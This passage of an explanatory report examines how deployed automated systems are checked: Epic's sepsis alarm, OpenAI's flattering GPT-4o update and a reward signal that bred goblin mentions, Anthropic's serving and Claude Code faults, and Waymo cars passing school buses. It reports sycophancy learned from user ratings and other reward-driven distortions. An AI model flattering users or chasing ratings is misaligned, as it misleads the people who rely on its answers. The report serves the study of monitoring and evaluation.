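The remedy is to count only the scores that come before the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. That sign is a proxy, since a doctor may order a lactate test without thinking of sepsis, or suspect sepsis for an hour before ordering anything. Sepsis-3 also leaves out patients who were never treated for infection, so the cases in which an alarm could help most may be missing from the ground truth, and better timing cannot fix that. NIST's finding that reliable labels are scarce applies even in a hospital,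 where staff record almost everything.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic responded in 2021 that the Michigan analysis had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of six suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients, and that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would indeed reduce false alarms, but the model would then have caught fewer than a third of the cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which summarises the model's performance at every threshold.

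How sepsis was defined better explains the gap between the two sets of figures. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports the researchers' view that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which they considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic also denied that its model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could look up the full formula. But a hospital cannot tell from the formula alone how the alarm will perform on its patients.

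Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new model adopts the Sepsis-3 definition and combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients.

The revised model predicted sepsis better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors' first relevant order, the AUC was slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90. The new alarm was live during the test, so it could have prompted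 the orders that define sepsis. To check for this, the researchers compared sepsis rates with those of earlier years and found no significant change.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. The model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms were correct (20%, compared with 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) likewise found about six false alarms for every true one.

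The 60% figure is also too favorable. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases, though some of those excluded were probably so ill on arrival that no alarm was needed.

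There is less evidence on whether patients benefit. Siwicki reported in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that Epic pointed in 2021 to a randomised study in MetroHealth's emergency department, in which its alarm led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The alerts in that study went to pharmacists as well as doctors. An alarm that discovers few new cases might still help by making staff act faster on cases they already suspect. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

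*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared a hospital system before and after clinicians could see Epic's scores. Afterward, 1.21% of all inpatients died, one third below the 1.82% forecast from the earlier period. Sepsis contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths, so the alarm would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to explain the whole drop, which is unlikely. The period with the alarm also lasted only four months, so the season or other changes in care could account for much of the difference.

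### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observed that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. For example, Michigan Medicine reported that sepsis alerts from Epic's original model rose sharply at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

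The agency asked which measures and data sources hospitals and companies use, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, and what prompts closer investigation. It also asked how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time, but it did not directly ask how to judge a device whose warnings change the outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues had already criticised the FDA's earlier principles for concentrating on predictive accuracy.

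Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance, so it imposed no new duties. In August 2026 *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, still described monitoring after deployment as rarely funded and even more rarely mandated. Only about 9% of FDA-authorised health AI tools came with plans for such monitoring, according to research cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

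### Why Michigan could run the test and many hospitals cannot

The Michigan researchers had not built the model, and they chose their own definition of sepsis instead of Epic's, which gave them what the IEEE standard calls technical independence. They worked for a university and its hospital, so Epic did not manage them, and they had no stake in its sales. They also had unusually good access to data because the hospital stored both the model's scores and the patients' medical results, so they could match the two without asking Epic.

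The researchers were less independent of their own hospital. One of them, Karandeep Singh, headed the committee that oversaw such tools at Michigan Medicine. The hospital had adopted the alarm and might have preferred not to learn that it worked badly. Academic hospitals expect their staff to publish, which probably helped the researchers report what they found.

Many hospitals have the same kind of records but nobody to analyse them. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the Michigan study urged health systems to support data scientists for this work and warned that more complex models might make local testing impossible. Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure an alarm's sensitivity precisely. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would have 66 cases. If its alarm caught a third of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly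 be between about 22% and 44%.

The new model makes it harder for small hospitals to rely on results from large ones. All four health systems in the 2026 study had trained it on their own patients, and the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Michigan's threshold could get an alarm that performs very differently. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model locally. Publishing a test does not ensure that hospitals act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

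## Two chatbot faults that their makers' checks missed

Hospital records eventually show whether a patient had sepsis, but a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot seldom has a record of whether an answer was right or helped the user. It relies instead on automated tests, user ratings, staff impressions and complaints. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of a fault that got past their checks before release and drew complaints from users. OpenAI's model had learned to flatter people. Errors in the computer systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models spoiled some of their answers, although the models themselves had not changed.

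### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals (such as correctness, safety and users' approval), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to their combination, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement.

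OpenAI checked the update in four ways, including offline and safety evaluations. Results generally looked good on the offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the required tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

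OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. The company looks at thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation.

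Finally, expert testers talked with the model to judge how it behaved, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem there without recording it as a test result. Either way, OpenAI's managers gave the good numbers more weight than a few people's unease.

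OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update, which a small number of users had tried in the A/B test, had gone out to a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

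OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. A/B tests compare a new version with the current one, so they can miss a problem that grows slightly with each release, such as a model becoming more flattering.

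After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. That last promise matters most, because the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update under such a rule.

### How ratings can rise as answers get worse

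A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to assess their business plans, 600 of which are sound and 400 bad. A candid version of the chatbot praises the sound plans and criticises the bad ones, while a flattering version praises them all. Suppose 80% of people with sound plans give praise a thumbs-up. Among people with bad plans, 40% give criticism a thumbs-up and 70% give praise a thumbs-up.

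| | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from people with sound plans | 480 | 480 |
| Thumbs-up from people with bad plans | 160 | 280 |
| Overall approval | 64% | 76% |
| Plans assessed correctly | 100% | 60% |

Approval rises by 12 points while the share of correct assessments falls by 40 points. Users rate the answer when they read it, and they asked because they did not know whether the plan was good. A user whose café fails a year later is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

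Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story. Among conversations that users had rated, these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, measured the potential for harm and usually could not see what happened to the user afterwards. Their result shows that users can approve of worrying answers, but not how often their approval is misleading.

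OpenAI's use of ratings was riskier because training rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up as evidence that the training had worked. Under the IEEE standard, checkers should test any tool they share with the developer. Here, they could have given the model plans that experts already knew were bad and counted how many it praised.

### Anthropic's serving errors

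Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and aims for equally good answers from all of them. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three errors that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected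 the routing on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach Amazon's and Google's services.

The error affected so many users because each sent many requests. If 1% of requests go to the wrong server at random, a person who sends 36 has about a 30% chance of at least one bad answer (1 − 0.99^36 ≈ 0.30). Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some people therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

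The second error, introduced on 25 August, was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain Thai, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic noticed a problem with its Opus 4.1 model fairly quickly. Some requests to that model were affected for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, according to a company notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The corruption continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

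The third error concerned how Claude chooses words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software picks at random from the most probable ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding them. When Anthropic's engineers rewrote this code in late August, they removed an older workaround that they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a bug that sometimes made the approximate method drop the most probable token. The bug appeared only intermittently, depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' reports fitted the bug. Anthropic did not give the share of requests affected by the second or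 third error.

A configuration check could in principle have caught the first two errors by confirming that each request reached the right type of server and that each server had the right settings. It would probably have missed the third, because the engineers had installed the code they meant to install.

Anthropic began receiving complaints in early August but could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still pass. The results also varied considerably from run to run. The complaints were confusing because each error produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in routing.

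Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Dropping the rules would be a poor remedy because they protect people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude.

### Why a fault can vanish in an average

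The first error began at under 1% of requests, and a fault of that size is very hard to see in an overall figure. Suppose a company has 100 servers that each handle 1,000 requests a day, and that one of them develops a fault:

| | Requests | Correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 healthy servers | 99,000 | 89,100 | 90% |
| 1 faulty server | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| All servers | 100,000 | 89,600 | 89.6% |

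If the fault affects 1% of traffic and causes a drop of 40 percentage points there, the average falls by 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 points. A slightly harder mix of questions could lower it as much. A test of 1,000 questions spread over all the servers would be little use, because chance typically shifts its result by about one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 90,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. Comparing the faulty server with a healthy one takes about 20 requests to each.

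Splitting the traffic helps only if the groups match the fault. If the faulty server is one of ten running the newest software version, that version's success rate is 86%, which still stands out over 10,000 requests. Now suppose 2,000 users send 50 requests each. With sticky routing, 20 of these users get all their answers from the faulty server and see about 25 failures instead of the usual 5. With random routing, every user can expect about 5.2 failures, so grouping by user doesn't help find the fault. Splitting also creates more chances for false alarms. An alarm with a 5% chance of going off for a healthy server will flag about five healthy servers in every hundred, so engineers have to set a stricter limit and may then miss small faults.

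The example assumes that someone knows which answers are correct. Anthropic's main planned remedy is to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. The company would know the correct answers in these tests because it can write questions with known answers. Engineers could also read every response to these questions without opening a customer's conversation.

OpenAI later used a split of this kind to trace a stranger fault. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. Responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. This led researchers to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned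 such creatures. By then the habit had spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and it increased again in GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality. As in the flattery episode a year earlier, a reward signal had changed the model's behaviour in a way that OpenAI had not intended, though this time the result was mostly harmless.

### Three more faults in Claude Code

Users complained about Claude again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the problems to three changes in the software around the model:

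- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of quality on most tasks, but users disliked the change and the company reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. The software should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it then did so at every turn. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
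- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing had revealed no harm, but a broader set of evaluations then included one with a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

At first, Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use of the product again failed to reproduce the problems users described. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff and the public were using different builds of Claude Code. Even tests of the public build could miss the memory bug, because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending in feedback or posting reproducible examples.

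The 2025 remedy, testing on live servers, can detect a badly served model, but in 2026 the servers were working properly and the faults were in the product built on top of them. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public build, to run broader tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

Some users could investigate for themselves because they had records of the agent's actions. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims, but the symptoms match closely.

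### Comparing the signals

The two companies' experience suggests how the main signals differ:

| Signal | Speed | Detail | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Can run before release and continuously afterwards | High: engineers know the question, answer and version | Cover only faults that someone thought to test for |
| User ratings | Days, once enough people have voted | Low: a click gives no reason | Favour pleasing answers and the views of people who bother to rate |
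| Expert impressions | Before release | Varies from a vague unease to a named fault | Reflect the taste of a few people, who may use a different version from the public |
| User complaints | After release: two days for GPT-4o, weeks for Claude | Often good on symptoms, poor on causes | Come from people who notice a fault and mind it |

Complaints revealed the fault sooner at OpenAI, largely because the whole public received the flattering model at once, whereas Anthropic's first error initially affected fewer than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests. Willison remarks that complaints about models getting worse are often unfounded, so Anthropic's early caution was reasonable. Anthropic has warned that teams without automated tests can only wait for complaints and cannot tell a real decline from noise.

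Complaints are an especially unreliable way to detect flattery. The people who objected in April 2025 had recognised the flattery, but users who believed the praise had no reason to object. The users a sycophantic chatbot might harm most over time were therefore among the least likely to report it.

### Whether a separate monitoring team would have helped

An internal monitoring team could have stopped OpenAI's update if it had been able to delay the launch. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had already noticed that something was wrong. Its members were not especially independent, since they had helped to shape ChatGPT's voice, but that familiarity probably helped them notice the change. They had no measurement to set against the A/B test, and no rule gave their judgement enough weight. A separate team without such a measurement or rule would probably have done no better.

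Giving such a team a veto could hold up good updates. Testers were right about this update, but OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. Without that number, nobody can say how often a vibe check's warnings are right or how many good updates a veto would delay. A sensible compromise would be to let the team delay a launch for a few days while it writes a test for the fault it suspects, which would have been quick to do for sycophancy.

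OpenAI's later reorganisation instead gave the people who judge a model's personality less managerial independence. In August 2025 it decided to merge their team, Model Behavior, then about 14 researchers, into the larger Post Training group, which improves models after their initial training, according to TechBriefly (2025). They now report to the head of a group that trains the models they judge. In 2026 OpenAI also placed its safety work within research. According to The Next Web, the company's reasoning was that safety staff could then influence a model from the start instead of only checking it before launch. This is an advantage, but it doesn't help much when the researchers and the safety staff disagree about a launch.

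A separate monitoring team at Anthropic would probably not have prevented the serving errors, but it might have shortened them. The bugs got through without anyone overruling a warning. The company lacked tests on each group of live servers and a way to match complaints to recent changes. A team whose only job was to watch the public product might have built both sooner. It would also have had less reason than developers to use an experimental build, though it would still have faced the same privacy rules.

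An internal team would also do little to reassure users who distrust the company. Anthropic says it never deliberately lowers quality to cope with demand, and it published far more detail than it had to, but the figures on affected requests are its own. After the 2026 faults, Fortune (2026) reported that some customers felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses and doubted that it had found every problem. An outside auditor with access to the routing records and past versions of the software could check the company's claims without reading anyone's conversations.

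## Robotaxis, school buses and whether a fix worked

Most of the figures about Claude's faults came from Anthropic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. The school district there had its own record of how the taxis behaved, because cameras on its buses film vehicles that pass while children are getting on or off.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a hinged sign on the side of the bus) is extended. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Software picks out possible violations, and staff at BusPatrol, the camera contractor, filter them. The district's police then decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a $300 citation.

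### What the cameras recorded

Austin ISD's school year began on 19 August 2025. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. Austin ISD's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, and the district reviewed its footage only after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

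The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), counted one incident, which the agency had learned of from the news. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (Waymo, 2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With it installed, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

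On 5 November Waymo assured Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon bus hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had paused, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

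Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. Early that month the district also lent it seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The cameras recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, which brought the total to 24. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date is probably slightly wrong.)

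Education Week (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot penalise anyone, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the violation of 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The NTSB also lists a violation on 14 January. Jim Harris's column in School Transportation News, *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, gives a total of 25 violations by 10 February.

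On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. The agency kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and the NTSB was still investigating in November.

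### Installed, filed and effective

The claim that Waymo fixed the problem could mean that it installed the update, that its recall complied with the law, or that its cars now stop for school buses.

A configuration check can show whether the update was installed. Waymo owns all the affected cars and knows which software each one runs, so its statement that every car had the update by 17 November is probably right. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished. The five violations that followed Waymo's assurance may therefore have involved cars still running the old software. In its letter, the district took them as proof that the update was not working, but it could not see which version each car had. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo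 for the software version involved in each incident. The violations in December and January came after 17 November, so the same doubt does not apply to them.

The recall report is evidence that Waymo complied with the rules, which require it to describe the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy. Waymo had no outside owners to notify and had updated every car more than three weeks before filing, so the recall itself changed nothing on the road. A complete report also does not prove that the remedy works. If NHTSA decides that the remedy was inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall.

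The bus cameras show that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. The update may still have corrected the fault described in the recall report, because the later violations may have had other causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that fault, the earliest from 25 September, while the district had counted 19 violations since August. At least seven of the district's cases therefore had some other cause, or Waymo had not connected them to the fault. On 12 January, the car stopped correctly, but then a person gave it a wrong answer. A regulator has to separate these causes to judge the remedy, even though they all put a child crossing the road in the same danger.

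### Comparing violations before and after

Counts from two periods can mislead if one period is longer or more cars were on the road. Analysts therefore divide by exposure, which is a measure of how much opportunity there was for the event to happen:

violation rate = violations ÷ exposure

Austin had roughly 60 school days between 19 August and 14 November, and roughly 45 between 17 November and 10 February. Harris puts Waymo's Austin fleet at just over 100 cars. For illustration, suppose that it had 100 cars in the first period and 150 in the second:

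| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 19 | 6 |
| School days (approximate) | 60 | 45 |
| Violations per school day | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Cars (assumed) | 100 | 150 |
| Violations per 1,000 car-days | 3.2 | 0.9 |

The daily rate of violations fell by 58%, and if the fleet grew as assumed, the rate per car fell by 72%. If the true daily rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The update probably reduced violations but did not end them.

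The best measure of exposure would be the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. A car-day spent mostly on motorways, or one that starts after the buses have finished, gives little chance of a violation. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week, according to techyes (2026). Calculating a violation rate would also require the number of encounters that went wrong in the same weeks.

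Most incidents could have come after the update, as NHTSA stated, even if the update made them less frequent. Suppose there were 10 incidents a week for 12 school weeks before the update and 4 a week for 36 school weeks after it. The total would be 120 before and 144 after, although the weekly rate had fallen by 60%. The inquiry may also have prompted Waymo to search its records more thoroughly. In Austin, however, only six of the 25 violations came after the update, so NHTSA presumably has many later incidents from other cities or from Waymo's own monitoring.

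A quiet spell is easy to misread too. The cameras recorded no Waymo violations between 19 December and 12 January. That is more than three weeks, but schools were closed for most of it and it contained only about five school days. If violations occur independently at a steady rate,

probability of no violations = e^(−rate × school days)

At the autumn rate of 0.32 violations a day, the chance of five days without a violation is e^(−1.6), or about 20%, so such a gap would have been unremarkable even if the update had done nothing. By a common rule of thumb, the number of violation-free days needed to show with 95% confidence that a daily rate is below some level is about 3 divided by that level. To show that Austin's rate had fallen to a tenth of its autumn value, the district would need about 95 school days without a violation, or more than half a school year.

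Waymo says it has received no citations in Austin since March, a period of roughly 100 school days. At the winter rate, there would have been about 13 violations in that time, so if the claim is correct and the cars still drive among the buses as before, the behaviour has become rare there. But the November 2025 update may not be the reason, since Harris reports that Waymo changed its software again after the car-park test. Citations are also an imperfect measure of violations, because somebody has to film the car and send the ticket. Waymo's claim is compatible with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents happened mostly before March or in places that issued no citations.

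### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash far less than people do. In February 2026, when they had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, reported these comparisons with human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo's figure |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 10 times fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 12 times fewer |
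| Airbag deployment | 5 times fewer |
| Any injury | 5 times fewer |

Waymo compares its crashes per mile with human rates in the same cities, on the same types of road and in the same conditions. This matters because city streets and motorways have very different crash rates. The result also depends on how completely the human figures record crashes, since drivers often do not report minor ones. Serious injuries are harder to leave unreported, so poor records alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in them. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because the expected number is too small for a reliable comparison. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, so at the national average 200 million miles would involve two or three deaths.

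Outsiders have had some part in this work. Peña says the method is peer-reviewed, and Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of its first 25 million driverless miles. They estimated that Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human-driven vehicles. Insurance claims are a useful check because the people who file them have no reason to protect Waymo. But because Waymo was a partner in the study, Swiss Re lacked the independence that the IEEE standard's classical arrangement requires.

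TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's approach to its safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough to deploy. The auditor confirmed that the approach follows an industry guide and an international standard. The audit was closer to a compliance check than a measurement of how the cars drive. Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision on software releases. Its members are the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives, so it has little managerial independence from the business.

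None of the violations in the recall report caused a collision, so none adds to Waymo's crash figures. Even a few collisions would hardly change the overall comparison with human drivers. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance and Waymo's cars injure 20. If the cars also injured one child beside a school bus, their total would be 21, still 79% below the human figure. The cars could therefore be much safer than people overall but much worse at driving near school buses.

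After the update, Waymo said its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The public figures do not establish this. Harris compares 25 violations by about 100 Waymo cars with about 8,000 by the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, and calculates that a Waymo car was 65 times as likely to commit one. This is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's early estimates imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, against perhaps 225 for a typical American car, and adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 15. The true ratio is probably lower, since many vehicles in greater Austin rarely meet the district's buses. The comparison also includes the months before the update. Settling the matter would require counts of how often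 Waymo's cars and human drivers encounter school buses.

The district objected most to the repetition. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison is harsh on Waymo, because a fleet of 100 cars meets far more buses than one person does. But a ticket can change how a person drives the next day, whereas a fault in shared software can recur in any car until engineers correct it.

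Waymo's refusal to pause during bus hours is more defensible if its overall safety record is accurate, because human drivers would have taken over many of those trips and might have injured more people. But the district was asking for a limited pause, and The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of 22 videos of the violations. Waymo has accepted such limits elsewhere. NHTSA recorded in 2026 that the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for the risk of its cars entering closed freeway construction zones.

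### What the crash-reporting order leaves out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, and must report less serious ones monthly if the damage is above a set value. The order also covers some crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise.

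A company does not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything under the order, because that is not a crash. NHTSA's opening summary therefore listed no reports from the manufacturer, although Waymo's field monitoring had detected an event on 22 September. The agency later had to ask Waymo separately for video of incidents that were "not reportable" under the order. Peña has asked Congress for a national repository of safety data such as crashes and miles travelled. It would have the same gap unless it also included traffic violations.

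Without a reporting duty, the public record depends on whether someone happens to check for violations. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations by Waymo around its buses. Austin's district had none documented either until it reviewed its footage.

Waymo doesn't run or fund Austin's school bus cameras, and they collect evidence independently of the company. BusPatrol has an interest in finding violations because fines pay for its system, but the district's police confirm each one, and Waymo accounts for only about 25 of some 8,000. The footage doesn't show why a car moved off, or what happened in cities without the cameras. NHTSA can obtain that information from Waymo, which faces penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it fails to answer. But NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the national rate of violations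 has fallen.

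## Measuring harm to chatbot users from their conversations

Austin's cameras recorded what Waymo's cars did beside a school bus, but there is no similar record of what people do after they close a chatbot. The chatbot's developer has the conversation, which may deal with the user's health, marriage or state of mind, but usually knows little about what happened afterward. Developers have started to search these conversations for signs of harm, but there are far too many for staff to read, and many users would object if staff tried.

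### How Clio summarises conversations

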